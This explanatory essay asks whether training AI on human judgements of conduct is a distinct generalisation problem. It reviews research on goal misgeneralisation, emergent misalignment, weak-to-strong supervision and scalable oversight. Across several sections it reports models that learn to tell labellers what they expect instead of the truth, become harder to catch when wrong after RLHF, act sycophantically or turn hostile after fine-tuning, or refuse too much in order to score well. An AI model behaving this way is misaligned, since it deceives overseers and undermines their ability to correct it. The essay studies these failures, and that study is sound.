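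One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build a more capable system that aims to produce what the recogniser detects. Even if the training set contains real happy people with high ratings and real suffering with low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. Cheap machines that imitate happy people would satisfy this rule. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

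Soares explains the mistake using three quantities: the number of happy-looking human shapes, their size, and how much each one matters morally. In nearly all human experience, such shapes have been people, roughly two metres tall, who matter. The last two quantities hardly vary in the examples, so the model learns nothing about them from the labels. If the materials for one adult-sized smiling machine would also make a thousand hand-sized ones, a model that only counts smiling shapes will rate the thousand small machines a thousand times higher than the large one. *Magical Categories*, an essay about the same proposal, concludes more generally that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

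Image classifiers can make a similar mistake. One trained on photographs of smiling people may well label a smiling doll "happy person", and relabelling ImageNet meant deciding what to do about toy guns. Soares compares the mistake to the tanks, but he thinks mistakes about value differ in that they could be both dangerous and hard to notice, because it might not occur to anyone to include a happy-looking machine labelled "worthless" in the training examples. He therefore wants systems that detect when their examples give little information about something and ask about it.

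His other example, the ontology problem, has no such easy counterpart. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. They believe matter consists of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system learns a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool still looks for atoms as basic objects, so it finds none and counts no diamond in any outcome.

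The system would then act on whatever small chance it still gives the old physics. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 99.9%. Action A would produce a tonne of diamond under the new physics and nothing under the old. Action B would produce nothing under the new physics and one gram under the old. The tool counts no diamond under the new physics for either action, so the system chooses B, which has an expected score of 0.001 grams, over A, which has an expected score of 0.

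Steiner doubted, for a similar reason, that a model trained to predict people would share their categories. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he argued that with enough resources, training for predictive power would push a model towards a more detailed description of the world than the one people use.

An image classifier always receives pixels, so the basic terms of its input never change. The nearest equivalent to such a change occurs in a classifier whose last layer reads features computed by another network. If a developer replaces that network, the old last layer may be useless, because its weights refer to features that no longer exist. The developer can fix this by running the original photographs through the new network and retraining the last layer. Soares suggested much the same fix for his system, which could reinterpret its training data whenever it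 improved its model of the world, although he thought this needed new ideas before anyone could use it.

Current reward models are closer to the image classifier. Their labels are attached to recorded text, which stays the same when a developer trains a newer model on it. The ontology problem would arise in a system that revises its own concepts while acting and has no developer to retrain it. This differs from ordinary image classification, but the difference comes from how the system works, not from whose judgement it learned. Soares's example shows this, since the amount of diamond in a box isn't a human judgement of behaviour.

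### Correct feedback and the wrong aim

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which a system received correct feedback throughout training and still learned to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In one case, an agent moves around a grid. It gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. The sensible policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

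The team trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" did about equally well. In games of 200 steps, the agent often created an unfamiliar situation by destroying all the monsters, and it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200, so more varied training fixed the problem without a new learning rule.

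Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the team replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent followed the bot and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own past rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. A stuck agent incurs little penalty, whereas one that competently follows the wrong guide does worse than one that moves at random. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures like following the wrong bot, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

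Both of these agents were produced by reinforcement learning, which Maxwell had excluded, but another example doesn't involve it. The team showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked dialogues about sums with two unknown values, such as $j + o - 6$. In each one, the computer asks for the unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Every example had contained a question, so "ask at least once" fitted them all. The failure closest to human judgements of conduct involves InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI trained on human feedback. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it also gave information that could do harm.

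Neither a cat classifier nor a model that only judges behaviour can fail in quite this way, because neither has skills it could use to pursue the wrong goal. If the model that judges behaviour has learned the wrong rule, it gives wrong verdicts, as the tank detector did. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a good reason to distinguish classifiers from systems that act, but a weaker reason to distinguish judging behaviour from judging photographs.

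Developers could make systems that are very capable in unfamiliar situations before those systems have the right aims there, which is a difficulty for Maxwell's expectation that whoever builds human-level AI will have solved generalisation by then. Suppose a laptop assistant deletes a file to free up disk space. If it has misjudged the file's size, it finds the disk still full and can correct its estimate. If it has misjudged whether the owner cares about the file, the deletion frees the space as planned and nothing in the computer shows that anything went wrong. Acting on a plan constantly exposes mistakes about the facts that matter to it, but only people can correct mistakes about what people want, just as only people can settle whether a laptop counts as a "notebook".

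### Testing reward models on unfamiliar material

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic early test of this question for reward models. They reasoned that nobody can directly check whether a reward model judges well in cases that people can't assess. Researchers can, however, train it on one kind of material, test it on another where they know the answers, and hope that methods that work there also work where nobody knows the answers. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

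Each of their reward models had to pick which of two replies better followed an instruction. The team built 69 pairs of training and test material in eight categories. Six categories were meant to involve large changes between training and test, for instance from one skill to another or from poor replies to good ones. The other two tested for particular mistakes, such as a preference for flattering replies. ChatGPT wrote much of the material, including many of the deliberately bad replies. An undergraduate checked samples from seven of the data sets and agreed with the intended answer 93.8% of the time on average.

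A model may fail on Spanish instructions only because it knows little Spanish, so accuracy alone can mislead. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide the model's accuracy on the new material by its accuracy after training directly on that material. In a second measure, before dividing, they subtract the accuracy that the original language model achieves by choosing the reply to which it assigns the higher probability as text. Suppose a model scores 72% after training on other material and 90% after direct training, and the original model scores 54%. The model then reaches $72/90$, or 80%, of its accuracy after direct training, and $(72-54)/90$, or 20%, is due to the training on other material.

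LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion weights, did surprisingly well when the test examples differed greatly from the training examples. After learning to judge replies to Python programming instructions, it judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones. Such easy-to-hard tests are related to weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels.

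The reward models did worse on the tests for particular mistakes. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though the model would receive $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise a sort of character familiar from internet text, who might well want $100, instead of learning to judge whether a reply follows the instruction. The models typically preferred replies to which the original language model assigned a high probability. Good answers about history are usually probable text too, which partly explains why the models had done so well on the large jumps.

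The team put the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven ways of training. The baseline was LoRA, a form of ordinary fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights. Several methods that work on the model's internal representations did better than LoRA. Mass Mean Shift, for example, takes the average difference between the model's internal activity on good replies and on bad ones, and uses it as a direction that separates the two. But these methods were still close to guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts.

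When the team could train on examples of the new material, ordinary LoRA was the best method for 81% of the data sets. This fits the same-problem view well, because it suggests that the models could represent the right distinction and mostly lacked examples that identified it. Mass Mean Shift isn't specific to judging conduct either, since a developer could use it to find the direction that separates tanks from empty woods. But the failures show that a broad test can make a model look better than it is. A developer who had tried only the jump from Python to history would have concluded that the model had learned to follow instructions.

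These were 2023 models, and today's are far more capable, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar material has not disappeared. The reward model that lost accuracy when researchers replaced some words at random comes from a 2025 survey, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) still tests other domains separately. A direct test of Maxwell's claim would need to compare reward models with image classifiers under an equally large shift, which neither paper does.

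### When training spreads too far

The models so far had learned a rule that was too narrow or irrelevant, but a model can also extend its training much further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility towards humans in conversations unrelated to code.

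At least two rules fit those examples: "put security holes in code" and "act against the user's interests". Only the second has consequences outside programming. In a comparison, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the broad change in conduct mostly didn't appear. The second rule doesn't fit these examples, because an assistant that gives a teacher the insecure code she asked for isn't acting against her interests.

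Inoculation prompting, which researchers proposed later in 2025, turns this into a remedy. If useful training examples also contain some bad behaviour, the developer adds an instruction to each example that explicitly asks for that behaviour, trains the model, and leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. However, the developer must know about the bad behaviour to ask for it.

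This method needs a model that follows instructions, so an ordinary image classifier could not use it. It is still not special in the strict sense, because the labels don't have to be judgements of conduct. If a developer fine-tunes a language model on summaries that are excellent except for many spelling mistakes, adding "make spelling mistakes" to the training prompts, and removing it afterwards, should help for the same reason.

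### What an automated search found

Researchers have proposed many remedies for particular kinds of bad behaviour, usually testing a few at a time. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that does some of this work, and reported that it reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described a much larger search, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods in total, so the results are a useful survey of what works.

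The agents trained small open models of about 2 to 7 billion weights and had roughly 30 minutes on one processor for each method. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and methods were scored on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour they closed. If a model resisted pressure in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

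For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Scores on a single benchmark could be misleading. When the team scored agents on only one test of prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in material the model processes, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so on one of them the model had become worse. Similar runs on jailbreaks produced gains that hardly carried over to other benchmarks. Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too much, a shortcut like relying on brightness in the tank example. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, methods that the team rejected because the model refused too many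 innocent requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted.

The methods use familiar techniques. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56% of them, and direct preference optimisation or something similar in 28%. Most methods combined examples built from templates, public data and the trained model's own answers. More than half used matched pairs of examples, which differ only in the one respect that should matter. For instance, one method for deception gave the model two documents that were identical except that one stated a fact and the other a falsehood, and trained it to affirm the first statement and correct the second. Photographing each clearing with and without a tank on the same day could have prevented the tank detector's error in the same way.

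It would be easy to conclude that the remedy is always better data, but the team's follow-up on sycophancy points the other way. They repeated the search on one small model and restricted what the agents were allowed to change:

| What the agents could change | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with plain supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with plain supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
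| Any data, plus a term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything within the general rules | 26.4% |

The added term penalises differences between the two copies' probabilities for the next word. It can keep the model close to its old behaviour on ordinary requests, or make its answer to a slanted question match its answer to a neutral one. The best unrestricted method first improved the copy by shifting its internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate it. Here the training objective mattered more than the data, but the evidence is thin because Chen and colleagues ran each version once, on one failure, and compared the results only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

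In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is much more capable than the small models, by changing only the training examples. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% probably overstates what the examples achieved, because the early version had already received some training on conduct and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

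The agents' remedies go beyond ordinary changes of data, but none of them seems to work only because the labels concern behaviour. Training a model to agree with a copy of itself, or to give the same answer to two versions of one input, is as useful for photographs as for conversations. A developer who knew which direction in a network's activity represented brightness could shift the activity along that direction too. On this evidence, Maxwell's third premise has held up fairly well, under a far more serious test than anyone had tried by 2019.

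The attempt covered failures that people had already recognised and built tests for. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have no target when a failure has no benchmark. Even their unseen benchmarks tested a known kind of failure in a new form, which may be closer to asking Steiner's model for 25 than for 33. A developer who knows that the digit worth 32 matters can quickly fix the problem by adding a few larger numbers to the training set. With conduct, often nobody has yet thought of the situation in which something missing from the training set would matter.

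## Behaviour the labeller cannot judge

Someone who thinks of a missing case can usually add it to the training set, if a person can label it correctly. Suppose the laptop assistant rewrites the owner's backup software in ten thousand lines of code. The owner can check that it runs, but she can't tell from the code whether it will restore her files after the disk fails. If she marks the work "desired", her label mostly records that nothing looked wrong to her. The assistant may have detected a fault she missed.

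### Honest answers and expected answers

Christiano described one obvious response to this in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, and called it the naive training strategy. A developer trains one AI system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The developer trains it to answer questions by ordinary supervised learning, using questions that people can reliably answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly when nobody else knows the answer. For example, if the system bought a share because it inferred from secret talks between executives that a merger was coming, it should report both the merger and the talks when asked.

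At least two policies fit such training. The intended policy is to report what the system has worked out about the world. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer scores well in training, for example by predicting what a person would say. Both policies give the same answer when the question is whether the office is open today. But a person who knew nothing about the talks might say that the share simply looked cheap, and a system that predicts what people say would give the same answer.

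Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. One is that people make predictable mistakes even on questions they are supposed to be able to answer. Suppose they get 20 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong in a predictable way, and each policy gives a probability of 0.99 to its own answer. Each label a policy matches adds about 0.01 to its penalty, and each one it fails to match adds about 4.6. The intended policy fails to match the 20 mistaken labels, so its total penalty is about 102. The instrumental policy predicts the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, so its total is about 10.

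Even if the labels contained no mistakes, a policy that answers honestly and one that predicts what people would say would fit them equally well, so inductive bias would determine which is learned. Christiano's other reason is that this bias may favour the wrong policy. A system that makes money probably has to predict people anyway, and it can reuse that ability to answer questions. To answer honestly, it may also have to learn to translate its own knowledge into language.

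He was fairly optimistic that some modified strategy could deal with both problems, though he expected many other problems. He thought a large fraction of the optimists in machine learning expect capable enough models to generalise in the intended way, which is close to Maxwell's view. He also thought many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

The intended and instrumental policies give different answers to hard questions, unlike the rival accounts of a person's wants in the easy goal inference problem, which could predict exactly the same behaviour. The problem therefore has the same form as generalising to a new situation, such as writing 33 in binary. But a developer can add 33 to the training set with the right answer, whereas nobody has the right answers to the hard questions.

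Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes a related argument that the best explanation of people's ratings also predicts their systematic errors. Two people discuss this claim in an online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might still specify the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. The other expects an AI system to acquire a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels, but thinks that training on ratings would make it pursue the rating process instead of the concept.

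The suggestion about a trillion examples is plausible for picnics and camping trips, because people can tell whether they enjoyed them. It is less promising for backup software, because the people supplying the extra labels would miss the same problems as before.

### A small model in place of the labeller

This is hard to test directly, because a researcher who can't judge the answers can't score them either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) avoided this problem by using a small language model in place of the human labeller. The small model often didn't know the right answers, but the researchers did, so they could score the results.

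The researchers first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for part of the data. The supervisor then labelled the rest, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation, a measurable kind of better-than-label generalisation, occurs if the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

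Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered $2/20$, or 10%, of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%.

Burns and colleagues applied this procedure to three families of tasks, and their study is the closest thing to a direct comparison between judgements of behaviour and other classification. The first family was 22 public text-classification tasks, on subjects such as science, sentiment and common sense. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling on OpenAI's own data, in which people had compared replies for training ChatGPT. All the models belonged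 to the GPT-4 family and had learned only to predict text. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

| Task family | Gap recovered by plain training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0, with the smallest supervisors, to over 40% | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
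| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the text of the replies first |

The confidence remedy replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture of that label and the student's own view. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. The remedy rounds the student's 80% up to 100% and, for the largest students, eventually gives it a weight of 0.75, so the new target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.3, but with this target it can stay near 0.8. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the remedy raised the typical share of the gap recovered on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

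In chess, students learned much less from far smaller supervisors. The team therefore had the supervisor train a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the final student. This helped considerably with chess, only a little with text tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

To improve the results for reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, before showing it any preferences. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. Without this step, stopping training at the best moment added about 5 points. With both changes, the share recovered reached 30 to 40%, close to the results for the other families. However, Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to choose when to stop, which a developer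 could not do in practice.

One of their side experiments was closer to the naive training strategy. They trained models only on correct answers to chess puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on harder puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, where help would be most valuable, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the training labels were perfect.

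### Why reward modelling did worst

In the reward modelling result, the only family made up entirely of judgements about an assistant's behaviour did worst, even though the same company used related models and one overall procedure throughout. This looks like good evidence for the different-problem view, but the families also differed in other ways that might explain the result.

Four of the 22 tasks in the text family were judgements of conduct from ETHICS, a collection of questions such as whether an excuse is valid or whether a statement about fairness is right. Burns and colleagues concealed the names of the text tasks in their graphs, so readers can't tell whether those four did worse than the others. The study therefore compares people's choices among ChatGPT replies with a mixture of other tasks, some of which are moral judgements.

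The training also differed. Students went through the text examples twice and stopped when they best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. They went through the preference data once, without this check. Many of the text tasks had probably appeared in some form in the models' earlier training data, since simple science questions are common online. The team balanced the text tasks so that half of the answers were "yes", which made the confidence remedy easier to apply.

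Noise is another obvious suspect, because people often disagree about which reply is better. Random mistakes in the test labels can't explain the low score by themselves, though. If a share $q$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$q + (1-2q)a.$$

Every difference between two models then shrinks by the same factor, $1-2q$, so the fraction of the gap recovered stays the same. In the earlier example, with 20% of the test labels wrong, the three accuracies become 56%, 57.2% and 68%, and the student still recovers 10% of the gap. Noise could matter in other ways, for instance by making the supervisor's mistakes more systematic.

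Scoring against people's choices also gives the ceiling model credit for learning any mistakes that labellers share, such as favouring long replies for no good reason. A student that judged replies on their merits rather than their length would lose points.

Burns and colleagues leave open why the text and reward-modelling results differ, but they offer two partial explanations of why some tasks go better than others. One is that a student may learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. In theory, a student trained plainly on unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. In practice, large students on the preference data often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the examples.

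Whether this happens depends on how easy the mistakes are to imitate. In one experiment, the team added the supervisor's opinion to each text question, so the student could match every label by copying it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence remedy it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. Students now did even worse on ordinary text classification than on reward modelling, although the underlying questions and the right answers had not changed. When the team instead replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, students could learn to ignore many of them.

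This shows that the form of the mistakes can by itself cause a very poor result, but not that it did so in reward modelling. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on the preference data, as they did on the other tasks. The team also warns that their results may be too optimistic. GPT-4 had not learned to imitate small language models, but it had read an enormous amount of human writing. People's mistakes might be much easier for a future model to imitate than small models' mistakes were for GPT-4, which is Christiano's worry about a system that already predicts people.

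Their other explanation is salience, meaning how readily the model already represents the distinction it has to learn. Training on the text of replies may have helped by making the qualities of a good reply more salient. On some text tasks, the team trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activity, using correct labels. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the student had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, compared with 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the right distinction easier to find inside the model, but finding it still required correct labels.

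### Later comparisons

If the subject of the labels caused the weak result, preferences should keep doing worst when other researchers repeat the experiment. They haven't.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) gave supervisors unfamiliar material to label, using images, text and preferences. They compare this to a radiologist reading scans from a different machine. One supervisor trained on normal photographs labelled photographs with 19 kinds of damage. For 11 of them, the student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

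The plain method recovered an average of only 1.8% of the gap on three image collections with natural shifts (new camera locations, new hospitals and different periods). For preferences, the team trained supervisors to judge helpfulness and then had them label replies for harmlessness. The students recovered about 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the supervisors had also learned from harmlessness data. These similar figures may overstate the method's resistance to the shift, because the students in the shifted version had three times as many examples. The measure also differed, because GPT-4o, another language model, judged the text that the trained students wrote.

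*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested three text tasks, none of which involved preferences. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a model with 14 billion weights as the student, plain training recovered 46% of the gap on science questions but only 4% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The 4% is lower than OpenAI's usual result for reward modelling, even though the task did not involve judging behaviour.

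*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the comparison for reward models only. It used six collections of preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with supervisors of 1 to 2 billion weights and students of 8 billion. When the test replies came from the same collection as the training replies, plain students averaged only about 1 percentage point below the ceiling.

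The table below gives some results for plain training from all four studies. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for harmless replies, where they are percentages of comparisons won.

| Material | Study | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |
| Photographs of objects | Jeon and colleagues | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 61% |
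| Satellite images, with shift | Jeon and colleagues | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 | −1% |
| Science questions | Lang and colleagues | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46% |
| Questions about a passage | Lang and colleagues | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 4% |
| Harmless replies | Jeon and colleagues | 59.8 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 23% |
| Helpful replies | *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 99% |

The results vary about as much within each kind of material as between kinds. Both rows for photographs of objects use the same pair of model designs on ImageNet, but the gap recovered differs by about 19 points. That difference is larger than the usual gap recovered for reward modelling at OpenAI, so a single comparison between kinds of material is weak evidence.

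The 99% for helpful replies also needs some caution, because the supervisor was only about 3 points below the ceiling and there was little to recover. In another pair of models, the supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling 71.31% and the student 71.50%, so the student recovered 173% of the gap. Such figures are almost no evidence of how well a student can surpass a supervisor when the task is really too hard for the supervisor. These models had also already learned to follow instructions, unlike those used by Burns and colleagues, so good replies were probably more salient to them.

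In the more useful result of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, plain students judging replies from a new collection were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on correct labels from that collection. Students trained on correct labels from the old collection were still 5.22 points behind, so only 1.15 points of the loss came from the supervisor's mistakes and the rest from the change of material. The collections differed a great deal. Preferred replies averaged 56 tokens (words or parts of words) in one and 389 in another, and some labels came from people and others from GPT-4.

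Ordinary distribution shift harmed these reward models more than weak supervision did, which agrees with Maxwell's emphasis on generalisation. But the supervisors were nearly as good as the students, so the result could easily be different for labellers who understand very little of what they label.

### Remedies for weak labels

Each of these later studies proposes a remedy, which gives us another way to test whether it matters what the labels describe. If preferences needed their own methods, a remedy designed for images or text should fail on them.

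Jeon and colleagues train a student on labels from several supervisors at once. The method starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then alternates between improving the student and adjusting each supervisor's weight according to how well the student's predictions fit that supervisor's labels. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the method used no ground-truth labels. With the shifts described above, using the same method with three supervisors raised the average gap recovered from 1.8% to 16% on images and from 22% to 59% on harmless replies.

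The method resembles Dawid and Skene's technique for estimating how reliable each labeller is, and it has a similar weakness when labellers make the same mistakes. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, but that tended to be enough for them to make different mistakes on unfamiliar material. If every labeller overlooks the same fault in the backup software, the method cannot correct the error by favouring a better one.

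Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer instead of the supervisor's label. Otherwise, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a somewhat better supervisor than GPT-2, this method raised the share of the gap recovered from 45% to 71% on science questions, and from 18% to 41% on questions about a passage.

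The student needs some correct labels to learn to estimate when its answers are reliable. Lang and colleagues took them from another collection of science questions, and the skill carried over well to similar material but failed on mathematical word problems. There, the student's estimates ranked a problem it could solve above one it couldn't only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A student trained on such problems reached 69%. Developers would have the least reason to trust this method on unfamiliar and difficult questions, where they would most like to use it.

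The remedy in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* penalises the student when its internal activity on a reply moves too far from that of a frozen copy. This is meant to preserve what the model already knew about good replies while it learns from imperfect labels. On other collections, the remedy reduced the loss caused by weak supervision from 1.15 points to 0.23 and increased training time by about 14%. It had no effect on some pairs of collections, and one student remained 2.6 points worse than its supervisor. The idea draws on earlier findings that fine-tuning can damage useful features a model has already learned, including in image classifiers.

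None of these methods requires the labels to be judgements of behaviour. They deal with mistakes, unfamiliar material and forgotten knowledge, which are also problems in classifying photographs.

### When people are the supervisors

A small model's mistakes stay the same while the student learns, but human labellers react to what a system does. In the dialogue on biased ratings, one participant describes how this could go wrong. If a system produces a misleading answer by accident, training discourages it if the labeller notices and encourages it if she doesn't. Over time, the misleading answers that survive are the ones people can't detect.

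*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that a language model's wrong answers became harder for people to spot after it was trained on human approval. Suppose a labeller used to catch 60 of every 100 wrong answers and now catches 40. She now approves 60% of wrong answers, up from 40%. Even if the system gives just as many wrong answers as before, a developer who looked only at approval would conclude that it had improved.

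This differs from ordinary image classification, where the photographs don't change in response to the labels. The difference arises because the labels are used to train a system that produces the next batch of cases. An image generator trained on people's guesses about which pictures are real photographs would also learn to make pictures whose flaws people miss. The finding is still a problem for the naive training strategy, which assumes that developers can pick out the questions people answer reliably, because training can turn questions that people used to judge well into ones they judge badly.

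One response is to use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, has a model label the examples itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. For instance, if a model can distinguish correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones, the correct labels should form such a set.

Burns and colleagues had already suggested consistency as one sign of the generalisation that developers want. It is useful because a labeller who guesses at random will contradict herself. But it can't distinguish between Christiano's two policies. "What is true" and "what a well-informed person would say" could both produce very consistent labels, and the second may be at least as easy to predict for a model trained on a great deal of human writing. Judgements of conduct add further candidates, since a strict moral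 code and a lenient one can each be consistent. Choosing between them still takes at least a few labels or instructions from people.

### Helping the labeller

The other response is to improve the labels. In AI-assisted labelling, a model helps the person judge, for example by criticising an answer or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which has won. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them.

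Suppose one system reports that the new backup software is safe, and another reports that it loses any file with an accent in its name. The owner can check this without reading ten thousand lines of code. She can create a file called "résumé", back it up, delete it and try to restore it. If the file can't be restored, she has a good reason to label the work "undesired", based on a fault she would probably not have found alone.

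As Burns and colleagues note, these methods usually rely on some helpful structure in the problem. An answer may be easier to check than to produce, or the problem may break down into parts that a person can handle. If the fault appears only when thousands of small decisions interact, the owner may have no simple test to run. She would then have to decide which system argued better, and the more convincing one may be wrong.

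These are the best candidates so far for special methods, because researchers proposed them specifically for supervising AI systems that people can't easily assess. But labellers need this kind of help because they lack knowledge, which also happens when the labels aren't about AI behaviour. A weak chess player who has to label the best move in a difficult position has the same problem as the laptop owner, and two strong players could help her by showing what happens after each move. Volkov and colleagues also needed someone who knew more than the labeller to find out that the photographed viper was really a sidewinder.

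However, the need will arise much more often with AI behaviour. For most photographs, an ordinary person can see everything that matters, and a dataset's creators can ask an expert about the rest. But developers want AI systems to do work that people can't do as well, so for some of that work there may be no human expert to ask. A general method for handling ignorant labellers might therefore be necessary for AI behaviour even if image recognition can do without one.

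## Choosing which cases to ask people about

Experts and AI assistants can improve the labels, but somebody still has to decide which cases to label. Steiner expected teaching a system to be hard work for people, but Maxwell thought it could be easy. In his procedure, the system finds every reasonable rule that fits the labels so far, constructs cases where these rules give different answers, and asks people about them. It repeats this until it can be reasonably confident about what people want in a particular situation. He compared this to how a visitor to a foreign country learns what the people there value.

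Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, because the learner chooses which examples people label. It looks well suited to failures like the one with binary numbers, where one question about 32 would distinguish the rule people have in mind from the rule of always writing 0 first.

### Ten questions instead of a thousand

Suppose a laptop holds 1,000 old files, sorted from the most recently opened to the least recently opened. The owner wants to keep every file up to some point in the list and is willing to lose the rest. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, including the ones that keep everything or nothing. The assistant asks about file 500. If she wants to keep it, the cut-off must come later, which rules out about half of the possibilities. The assistant then asks about file 750, and so on. Ten such questions are always enough to find the cut-off, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$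 is more than 1,001.

If the assistant picked ten files at random instead, about 167 possible cut-offs would remain on average. To find the exact cut-off, the assistant needs answers about the two files next to it, which would take about 667 random questions on average.

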